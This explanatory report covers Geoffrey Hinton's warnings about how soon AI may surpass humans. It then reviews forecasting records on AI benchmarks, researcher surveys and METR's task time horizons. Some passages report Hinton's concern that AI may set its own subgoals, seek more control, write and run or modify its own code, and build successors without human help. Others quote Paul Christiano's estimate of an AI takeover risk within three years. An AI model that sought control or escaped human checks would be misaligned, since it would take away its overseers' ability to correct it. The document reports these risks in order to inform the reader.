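# Whether AI could become smarter than humans sooner than expected, and what that would mean for jobs and for AI that writes and runs its own code

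## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people need intelligence for, such as understanding language, recognising images and writing programs. Whether and when such systems will outdo people is an old question in the field. It reached a much wider public in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, left Google and warned that AI might become smarter than people far sooner than he had assumed. He also worried that AI could take people's jobs and that companies would let AI systems write and run their own code.

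Hinton had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, programs in which many simple connected units learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he and his colleagues proposed backpropagation, a method for training such networks, in the 1980s, and in 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. His achievements don't make him a reliable forecaster (in 2016 he predicted that AI would soon outdo radiologists at reading scans). But he knew the technology as well as anyone, and for years he had thought it inferior to the brain.

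### What Hinton said in 2023

Hinton had worked part-time at Google for a decade. CNN reported that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", though he said the company had acted very responsibly. He said his age was also a factor. He told The New York Times that he had thought smarter-than-human AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but that he obviously no longer thought so.

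Those words withdraw an estimate without putting another in its place. He did offer a replacement that week, tentatively: 5 to 20 years, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. Counted from 2023, the old figure points to somewhere between 2053 and 2073, or later, and the new one to between 2028 and 2043. The switch was recent. In a 2021 address to graduates in Mumbai he had called the prospect of robots taking over "a very long way off" and said that autonomous weapons frightened him much more. (A robot takeover and a machine smarter than people are different events, so the 2021 remark is only a rough guide to what he then thought about intelligence.)

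He was less exact about jobs. In the Times interview he said AI could eliminate them. By October 2023 this had become his biggest immediate worry. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reported that he told the television programme 60 Minutes that a whole class of people might become unemployed as more capable systems replaced them. He gave no number or date.

Hinton's worry about code, as the Times paraphrased it, is that AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from the vast amounts of data they analyse, and that this becomes dangerous once people and companies let the systems run the code they generate. A faulty program has no effect until it runs, so a programmer who reads it first can catch the mistake. If the system that wrote the program also runs it, the mistake can take effect before anyone has checked the code.

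Two days after the Times article appeared, Hinton spoke at EmTech Digital, a technology conference. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he again raised the possibility of AI learning to write and execute programs. He also warned that someone would sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that getting more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. He noted that some versions of the technology could already do this. Researchers now call this general kind of system an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can act, see the result and act again.

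In the 60 Minutes interview, he suggested that AI systems might eventually write code to modify themselves. This is a much stronger claim than the one in May, because an AI system can write and run its own code, such as a script to sort a spreadsheet, without changing itself.

### Why he changed his mind

Hinton's main reason concerns how knowledge spreads. A trained AI system, called a model, has weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. In a neural network, they are the strengths of the connections. Anyone who has the weights can load them onto another computer to make a copy that behaves the same way.

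Copies can therefore learn together. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said at EmTech. Suppose a developer runs n identical copies of a model and gives each a different batch of text. Copy i computes a small change to the weights, Δᵢ, that would have improved its answers on its batch. The copies exchange these changes, and each adds the average, (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n, to its weights. The copies remain identical, and each has learned something from all n batches although it processed only one.

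People cannot share knowledge this way. Every brain is wired differently, so the connection strengths in one would be useless in another. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student slowly rebuilds it from them. Hinton gave the example of quantum mechanics, which he said he could teach only through "a long, painful process". He also concluded from the same fact about weights that a model can run again on other hardware when its own fails, whereas a person's knowledge dies with the person.

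His wording is too strong for the chatbots people use. Developers usually hold a model's weights fixed after release, so something that comes up in one conversation does not reach the other copies unless the developer trains the model again and releases new weights. Copies do pool what they learn during training, when models get most of their knowledge, so the advantage is still large, and it grows with the number of machines a developer can afford.

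Hinton also told 60 Minutes that people have about 100 trillion neural connections and the biggest chatbots about 1 trillion, and he said at EmTech that models hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Together, the two remarks would make a model's connections about 100,000 times as good at storing knowledge. That number is unreliable because a weight in a program is not the same sort of thing as a connection in a brain, there is no agreed unit of knowledge, and a model takes in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The remarks still support a weaker but surprising claim, that a network much smaller than a brain, by this crude count, can hold more facts than any person. Hinton thought the volume of data mattered in its own right, since a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss.

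Hinton also argued from the trend, suggesting that people take the difference between the AI of five years earlier and the AI of 2023 and project it forwards. "That's scary," he said, as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. This seems the weakest of his reasons as he gave it, because it rests on an impression of progress and assumes that progress would continue at the same rate. It is also the easiest to check, since people have measured AI progress a good deal since then.

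Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the bleak conclusion. He disputed the idea that machines will "dominate humans simply because they are smarter". Someone could agree with him on that and still accept everything Hinton said about timing.

### His estimate in late 2026

Hinton, who is 78, predicted at a conference in New York shortly before June 2026 that AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

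Hinton last put a number on the timing in mid-November 2026, just before he joined European Union leaders at a summit in Dublin (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) reported his words in Danish. Hinton said he had been telling people that these systems would get smarter than us "maybe within 10 years". He said he then heard lectures in which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, put it at perhaps 18 months, which he found frightening.

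According to the headline of Sanganee's article, a Nobel-winning professor warned that AI will kill us in three years. The headline combines two people's predictions about different events. The three-year figure came from Christiano, whom Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted telling an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton, the professor, gave a figure of 10 years, qualified with a "maybe", for machines becoming smarter than people.

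Ten years from November 2026 is 2036, near the middle of the range Hinton gave in 2023. Judging by his figures, he made one very large revision, in 2023, and has roughly stood by it. His other remarks suggest that his view has shifted further. At the same Toronto event, he conceded that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. A few days later, in an interview described in Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he said that AI systems are close to being able to develop their own successors without human help, though he gave no date. One plausible reading is that he had been repeating the 10-year figure and has become less sure it is short enough.

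### What "smarter than humans" can mean

CNN's report on Hinton's departure mentioned that in early tests and a demonstration, GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had drafted lawsuits, passed standardised exams and built a working website from a hand-drawn sketch. It did better than many people on some exams, but no law firm could have left it to handle a case unsupervised.

So it matters which comparison a speaker has in mind. The easiest to make is on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. Benchmark results are clear but narrow. Being better than humans at a profession requires much more, because a job includes tasks that nobody wrote down, long projects, work with other people and responsibility for mistakes. Being better at all work is harder still. AI research is one profession, but surpassing humans at it would have consequences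 that the others lack.

Forecasters use three terms for the more general levels:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Definitions vary a great deal, and two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may only disagree about what would count.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
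- Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

These terms don't form a strict order from less to more capable. HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and nursing, and it has a condition about cost. A system could be superintelligent at mathematics, law and engineering, but if robots were still too clumsy or too expensive to replace a plumber, HLMI as the survey defines it would not have arrived. This is one reason the same person can give a later date for HLMI than for AGI.

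Hinton said in 2023 that AI could "get smarter than people", which fits more than one of these. His recent comparisons suggest he means the top end. In Toronto he compared humans controlling such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and added that the real gap in intelligence could be much greater.

### Sooner than whose expectation?

A range like "5 to 20 years" has no probability attached to it, and "maybe within 10 years" is even vaguer. Forecasters who want others to be able to compare and check their predictions usually give a median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2080. Her median is 2040, but she is not predicting that AGI will arrive that year, and she shouldn't be very surprised if it came in 2033. She can't give an average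 date instead, because the remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI never arrives, and "never" can't be averaged with dates. For a group, researchers often report the median of the members' answers, which can hide enormous disagreement.

"Sooner than expected" therefore depends on whose expectation is meant. Hinton was comparing his new view with his earlier one and with what he thought most of his colleagues believed. He also said that a few people had believed all along that AI could get smarter than people, and they had less to revise. Surveys of AI researchers and predictions by professional forecasters provide two more baselines, and the baselines differ.

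"Sooner than expected" can also mean two things: that forecasters have brought their dates forward, or that an event has happened before the date they gave. Hinton brought his date forward in 2023, which tells us about the judgement of one very well-informed person and only indirectly about AI. An event happening early would be much better evidence. Nobody can check this for superintelligence, which has not arrived, but we can check it for smaller milestones that people forecast and that AI has since passed or missed.

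### How the three parts connect

AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to affect jobs. An employer can hand a task to an AI system as soon as the system does it well enough and cheaply enough, even if the best human would do it better. *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel e "pai" da IA* (Martins, 2026) reports Hinton's estimate that in under a decade we will know whether AI has brought radical abundance or mass unemployment, inequality and social collapse.

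Better programming ability can also speed up AI development, because AI is software. Researchers write code to prepare data and to train and test models. A model that programs well can take over some of that work, so the next model may arrive sooner and program better. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, this cycle continues with little or no human work. A model has to run code as well as write it to take part, because experiments involve running code. So the permission to run its own code, which worried Hinton in 2023, also makes AI useful to the companies that develop it.

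In September 2026 Hinton co-authored a version of this argument with others including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, another leading AI developer. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, summarised their case that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Whether it would depends partly on how much of the research is programming and how much is waiting for compute, the calculation needed to train or run a model, because faster coding does not by itself produce more chips. If research did speed up that much, every forecast about jobs would have to change accordingly, and workers and governments would have less time to adapt, which is one of the risks the co-authors listed.

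## Has AI progress outrun the forecasts?

Since 2021, AI has beaten most forecasts of its scores on mathematics and programming tests, sometimes by years. It has also fallen short of many predictions, especially those about driverless cars and those company leaders made in public. The answer therefore depends a lot on which predictions one counts. The clearest evidence comes from written forecasts with a number and a date.

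### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. He asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would have on four benchmarks at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%.

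For June 2022, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the range to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability. They came closer on a video-recognition test (73.0% forecast, 75.3% achieved). They were too optimistic on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers handle pictures altered to fool them (70.4% forecast, 66.6% achieved).

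The forecasters' large error on MATH was partly due to luck. Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, their forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the same forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so the jump still came about three years early. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50%.

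The second year went differently. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several groups' forecasts with the best scores of June 2023, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. Steinhardt's own registered forecasts were close behind, though slightly too high on MATH. AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament came next, followed by the tournament's superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of predicting world events, whose forecasts were too low. Hypermind came last. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a ranking, and Steinhardt had to judge the tournament groups by their forecasts for 2024 because nobody had asked them about 2023. Still, it seems that people who followed the field closely, and had just been badly surprised, could correct themselves within a year.

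The same tournament covered climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* scored 38 of the tournament's questions after they resolved and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so their low AI forecasts don't seem to reflect a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

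### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task. In 2016, the combined answer of 352 researchers was 2061. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with 738 respondents, found a date only two years earlier, 2059. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the combined answer of 2,778 researchers was 2047.

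The estimate of "30 to 50 years" that Hinton abandoned in 2023 had been an ordinary view, since his colleagues' combined answer in 2022 was 37 years. Many of them also shortened their estimates within months of him, though by much less.

The forecast dates are much less reliable than they look. AI Impacts asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. The occupations question defined "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation too. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a combined answer of 2116 for occupations in the 2023 survey, 69 years later than for tasks. The occupations answer in the 2022 survey was 2164.

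*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes the difference to full automation also requiring economic deployment. That doesn't fit the question, because AI Impacts told respondents in both definitions to think about feasibility and leave adoption aside (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). A more likely explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a lorry driver at work, with all the odd situations that come up, while "task" makes them picture something small and well defined. If so, many respondents had not thought through what HLMI would involve, and it isn't obvious which of their two answers deserves more weight.

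Smaller choices also affect the forecast dates. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the probability reaches 50%, and others for the probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts the forecast by 10 to 15 years. To get a single date, analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The change between surveys is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the questions stayed nearly identical. But AI Impacts recruited from six venues in 2023 and only two in 2022, so part of the change could come from who answered (AI Impacts, *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things*).

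Earlier polls give another reason for caution. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013 and got a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, much earlier than the AI Impacts survey of 2016. Their definition was looser, since a machine only had to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also mention that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. The 2023 answer was 24 years ahead. None of these dates has arrived, but the surveys also included questions about narrower achievements, and one of those forecasts can already be checked.

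### An open problem by 2054

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One question was about when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The researchers' median date was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That was slightly later than the estimate from the survey a year earlier, which was 2050, or 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

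In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the median researcher's forecast, which was less than two years old, was off by 28 years.

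A better-informed panel did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. For *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert said 60% by 2040. Substantial assistance is an easier condition than a solution, so the two sets of answers aren't strictly comparable. Even with the easier condition and a later start, the typical expert evidently did not expect it within about a year.

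Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours who has argued for years that AGI may come soon, gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. That wasn't an absurd forecast, since a 7% chance is slightly higher than the chance of four coin tosses all landing heads, but he now calls it "woefully off". He had thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, which AI was already doing, and having new insights. Many people in the field shared that view, which is probably the main reason AI's mathematical work in 2026 surprised them. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

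### The LEAP panel on capabilities

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, and his October 2026 article compares his forecasts, the panel's forecasts and the outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, here 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs. Annualised revenue is current revenue scaled up to a full year.

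| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
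| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, annualised | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five are wrong in the same direction. Todd forecast a time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track when he wrote. He also forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which may turn out too high.

The panel's members disagreed a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. The institute put some of its earlier questions to the panel again in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters had both raised their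 expectations of AI's impact.

In Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the preceding 18 months, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that anyone who heard a leader say "six months" and assumed 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well. He says he underestimated progress too. The outcome fell within his range for three of his five LEAP forecasts, and the other two forecasts were far too low.

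Short-range forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews forecasts made in mid-January 2026 about what AI would do that year. By early March, the forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too conservative.

### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can be big news

Todd blames some of his wrong forecasts on underestimating small gains on hard tests. A rise from 2% to 4% is proportionally as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

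Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. One forecaster expects it to rise two points every six months. Another expects it to keep doubling, but it would soon pass 100%. A third therefore applies the growth to the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 2% the odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. At 4% they are 4 to 96, or 0.0417, which is 2.04 times as high. Multiplying the odds by 2.04 every six months and converting them back to percentages gives the last column.

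| Months | Add 2 points | Double the score | Multiply the odds by 2.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 18 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 24 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 30 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 36 | 14% | impossible | 60% |

All three forecasters saw the same two scores. After two years, the first expects 10% and the third 26%. A year later, the first expects 14% and the third 60%. The odds column rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top, roughly as scores on many benchmarks have.

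FrontierMath fits the pattern well. The best score was 2% in late 2024, about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The odds of a correct answer rose about 33-fold over the first 12 months or so. Had they kept growing at that rate for another nine months, the score would have reached about 90%. The 54-point rise in 2026 was therefore close to a continuation of the trend, even though it looks like a sudden acceleration.

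This is easier to see afterwards, because on a test of 100 questions, going from 2% to 4% means only two more right answers, which could be luck. The method also fails when progress slows for some other reason, as it did on a well-known programming benchmark in 2025.

### A group that got 2025 about right

That benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in Python software. The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, included it in a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results.

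| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

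Forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench. Some of them had made the odds argument above, that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and this time it led to wrong forecasts. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected the public to worry about technology far more than it did.

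The AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and they were right. Todd, who answered the LEAP survey months later and was more optimistic than most of its panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026. Most of the LEAP panel's forecasts were more than a year too slow. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of its respondents expected HLMI by 2030. People with that outlook were not generally surprised by the 2025 test scores, so Todd's "almost everyone" needs an exception for them.

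### Forecasts that ran too fast

Driverless cars are the best-known case of AI progress falling behind forecasts. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully driverless cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company building the system. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by then. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they have spread far more slowly than those forecasts implied. AI researchers seem to have learned from this. According to *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, truck driving was the only task whose expected date moved noticeably later.

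Driving requires more reliability than mathematics, which helps explain why the two went so differently. A model that proves one in a hundred of the theorems it attempts is already useful, because a computer or a mathematician can check the proofs and discard the rest. A car that handles 99 junctions in a hundred still needs a driver. Forecasts based on a system's best performance will tend to be too optimistic wherever failures are serious and nobody can filter them out first. The one benchmark on which Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic was also the only one that measured reliability under unusual conditions.

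Public predictions by famous people have a poor record too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and only one was right. The correct prediction was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four wrong predictions were Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

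Some of these misses are worse than others. By September 2026, AI was writing most of the code inside the companies that build it, according to an article Hinton co-authored that month. Amodei was wrong about the date and about programmers in general, but inside those companies the change he described was well under way within a year. Todd's rule of 6 to 18 months fits that case fairly well. It doesn't account for Musk's prediction, which is now almost a year overdue, or Hinton's, which was off by many years.

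*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. It describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027, and it includes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. They reached 65% by averaging within categories of prediction first. Averaging over all the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider that a worse measure. By July 2026 their estimate had risen to about 75%, and Todd, citing a later update from the project, puts the pace at 70 to 90%.

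The scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, overestimated the pace of AI progress, but by less than most experts underestimated it. The scenario also underestimated revenue, with its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's contribution to the speed of AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

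### Does "almost everyone was too slow" hold up?

The AI Forecast Ledger and Todd reach nearly opposite verdicts because they picked different forecasts. The most prominent predictions are usually the boldest, so a list of them will include many that expected faster progress than occurred. LEAP asked everyone on its panel the same questions, which is a much better way to find out what informed people believed, so Todd's evidence should count for more for that purpose.

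His side of the argument has a selection problem of its own. If a forecast says something will happen in 2054, it can be proved wrong in 2026 only if the event happens early, which means the forecast was too slow. If the forecast was too optimistic, nobody will know for decades. Any tally made today that includes long-range forecasts will therefore lean towards "too slow", even if forecasters had no bias. The problem affects shorter forecasts too. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) could score only 69 of 111 questions because the rest had not clearly resolved.

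A stricter test uses only forecasts whose date has come. On these the record is more mixed. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest two of the four results were far above the forecasts, one slightly above and one below. In the AI Digest survey two of the five benchmark scores were well above the forecasts, two were close and one was below. An early analysis of Metaculus's AI questions even found weak signs that its users had expected more progress than occurred. Underestimates still outnumber overestimates, and the largest errors on capability tests are nearly all underestimates, but "almost everyone" was not always wrong and not always in the same direction. (The LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 aren't quite due, but AI had already passed several of them months early, so waiting until 31 December can't rescue them.)

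Many of the misses also have a common cause. MATH, FrontierMath and the Millennium problem all concern mathematics, and the same advances in language models drove all three results and the programming results. The ten misses may therefore reflect one surprise, which would make them weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI progress than ten independent misses would be.

Another worry is that benchmarks become targets. Developers advertise their scores on well-known tests and assign staff to raise them. Sarma and colleagues note that test questions have leaked into training data, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. A forecaster could therefore predict AI's abilities correctly and still underestimate its scores.

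That probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 had no known answers to leak. Revenue also beat the forecasts of superforecasters and of people who expected HLMI by 2030, and it isn't a test that a developer can train a model to pass. SWE-bench scores ended 2025 below their forecast even though developers were targeting the benchmark.

It is less clear how far all this should move anyone's date for HLMI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued that it was several decades away. A central disagreement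 between them was how far benchmark scores reflect the ability to do real work. Someone who shares Erdil's view can accept that AI outran the forecasts on FrontierMath without changing their date for HLMI. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are harder to discount in this way, because solving such problems is a research mathematician's job.

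## How fast are AI capabilities rising?

One more benchmark score would not settle the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, and no single test gives a continuous record of progress because benchmarks saturate so quickly. Two measures avoid this problem. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Both measures have risen very fast, and there is decent evidence that the pace picked up around 2024. But they mostly cover work that a computer can grade, and models do noticeably worse when people judge the results.

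### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It used length because agents usually have the knowledge for each step of a task, and more often fail at stringing many steps together.

METR first has to time people doing the tasks. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that about four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the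 failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours. The ordinary average would be 3.7 hours, so the geometric mean gives less weight to one slow person. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the tasks.

Next METR puts the model in a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools and runs the loop, and has it attempt each task six separate times. A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The calculation doesn't include how long the AI takes.

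METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A high α means a strong model, and a high β means its success falls off quickly as tasks get longer. Because the equation uses log₂(t), each doubling of task length subtracts β from the left side and so divides the odds by the same factor. At the 50% point, the odds are 1 and the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, or t = 2^(α/β).

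Take Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. METR puts its 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. The odds are 4 to 1 at the shorter length and 1 to 1 at the longer one. Going from the first to the second takes about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. That is enough to work out the rest of the curve:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
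|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The model's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, so it can still complete some tasks longer than 12 hours, but it fails too often at 12 hours for anyone to rely on it. Someone who needs four successes in five has to use the 80% horizon, which is a tenth as long.

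### From two seconds to twelve hours

METR has applied the method to models going back to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
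| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, which multiplies the time horizon by about 3.6 each year. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days and the yearly factor is about 6.9. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days and the yearly factor is about 17, though this estimate rests on few models.

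Projections depend heavily on which trend is used. If a 12-hour horizon doubles every 196 days, it reaches about 160 hours, or four working weeks, after two years. If it doubles every 131 days, it reaches about 570 hours in the same period, which is more than three months of work.

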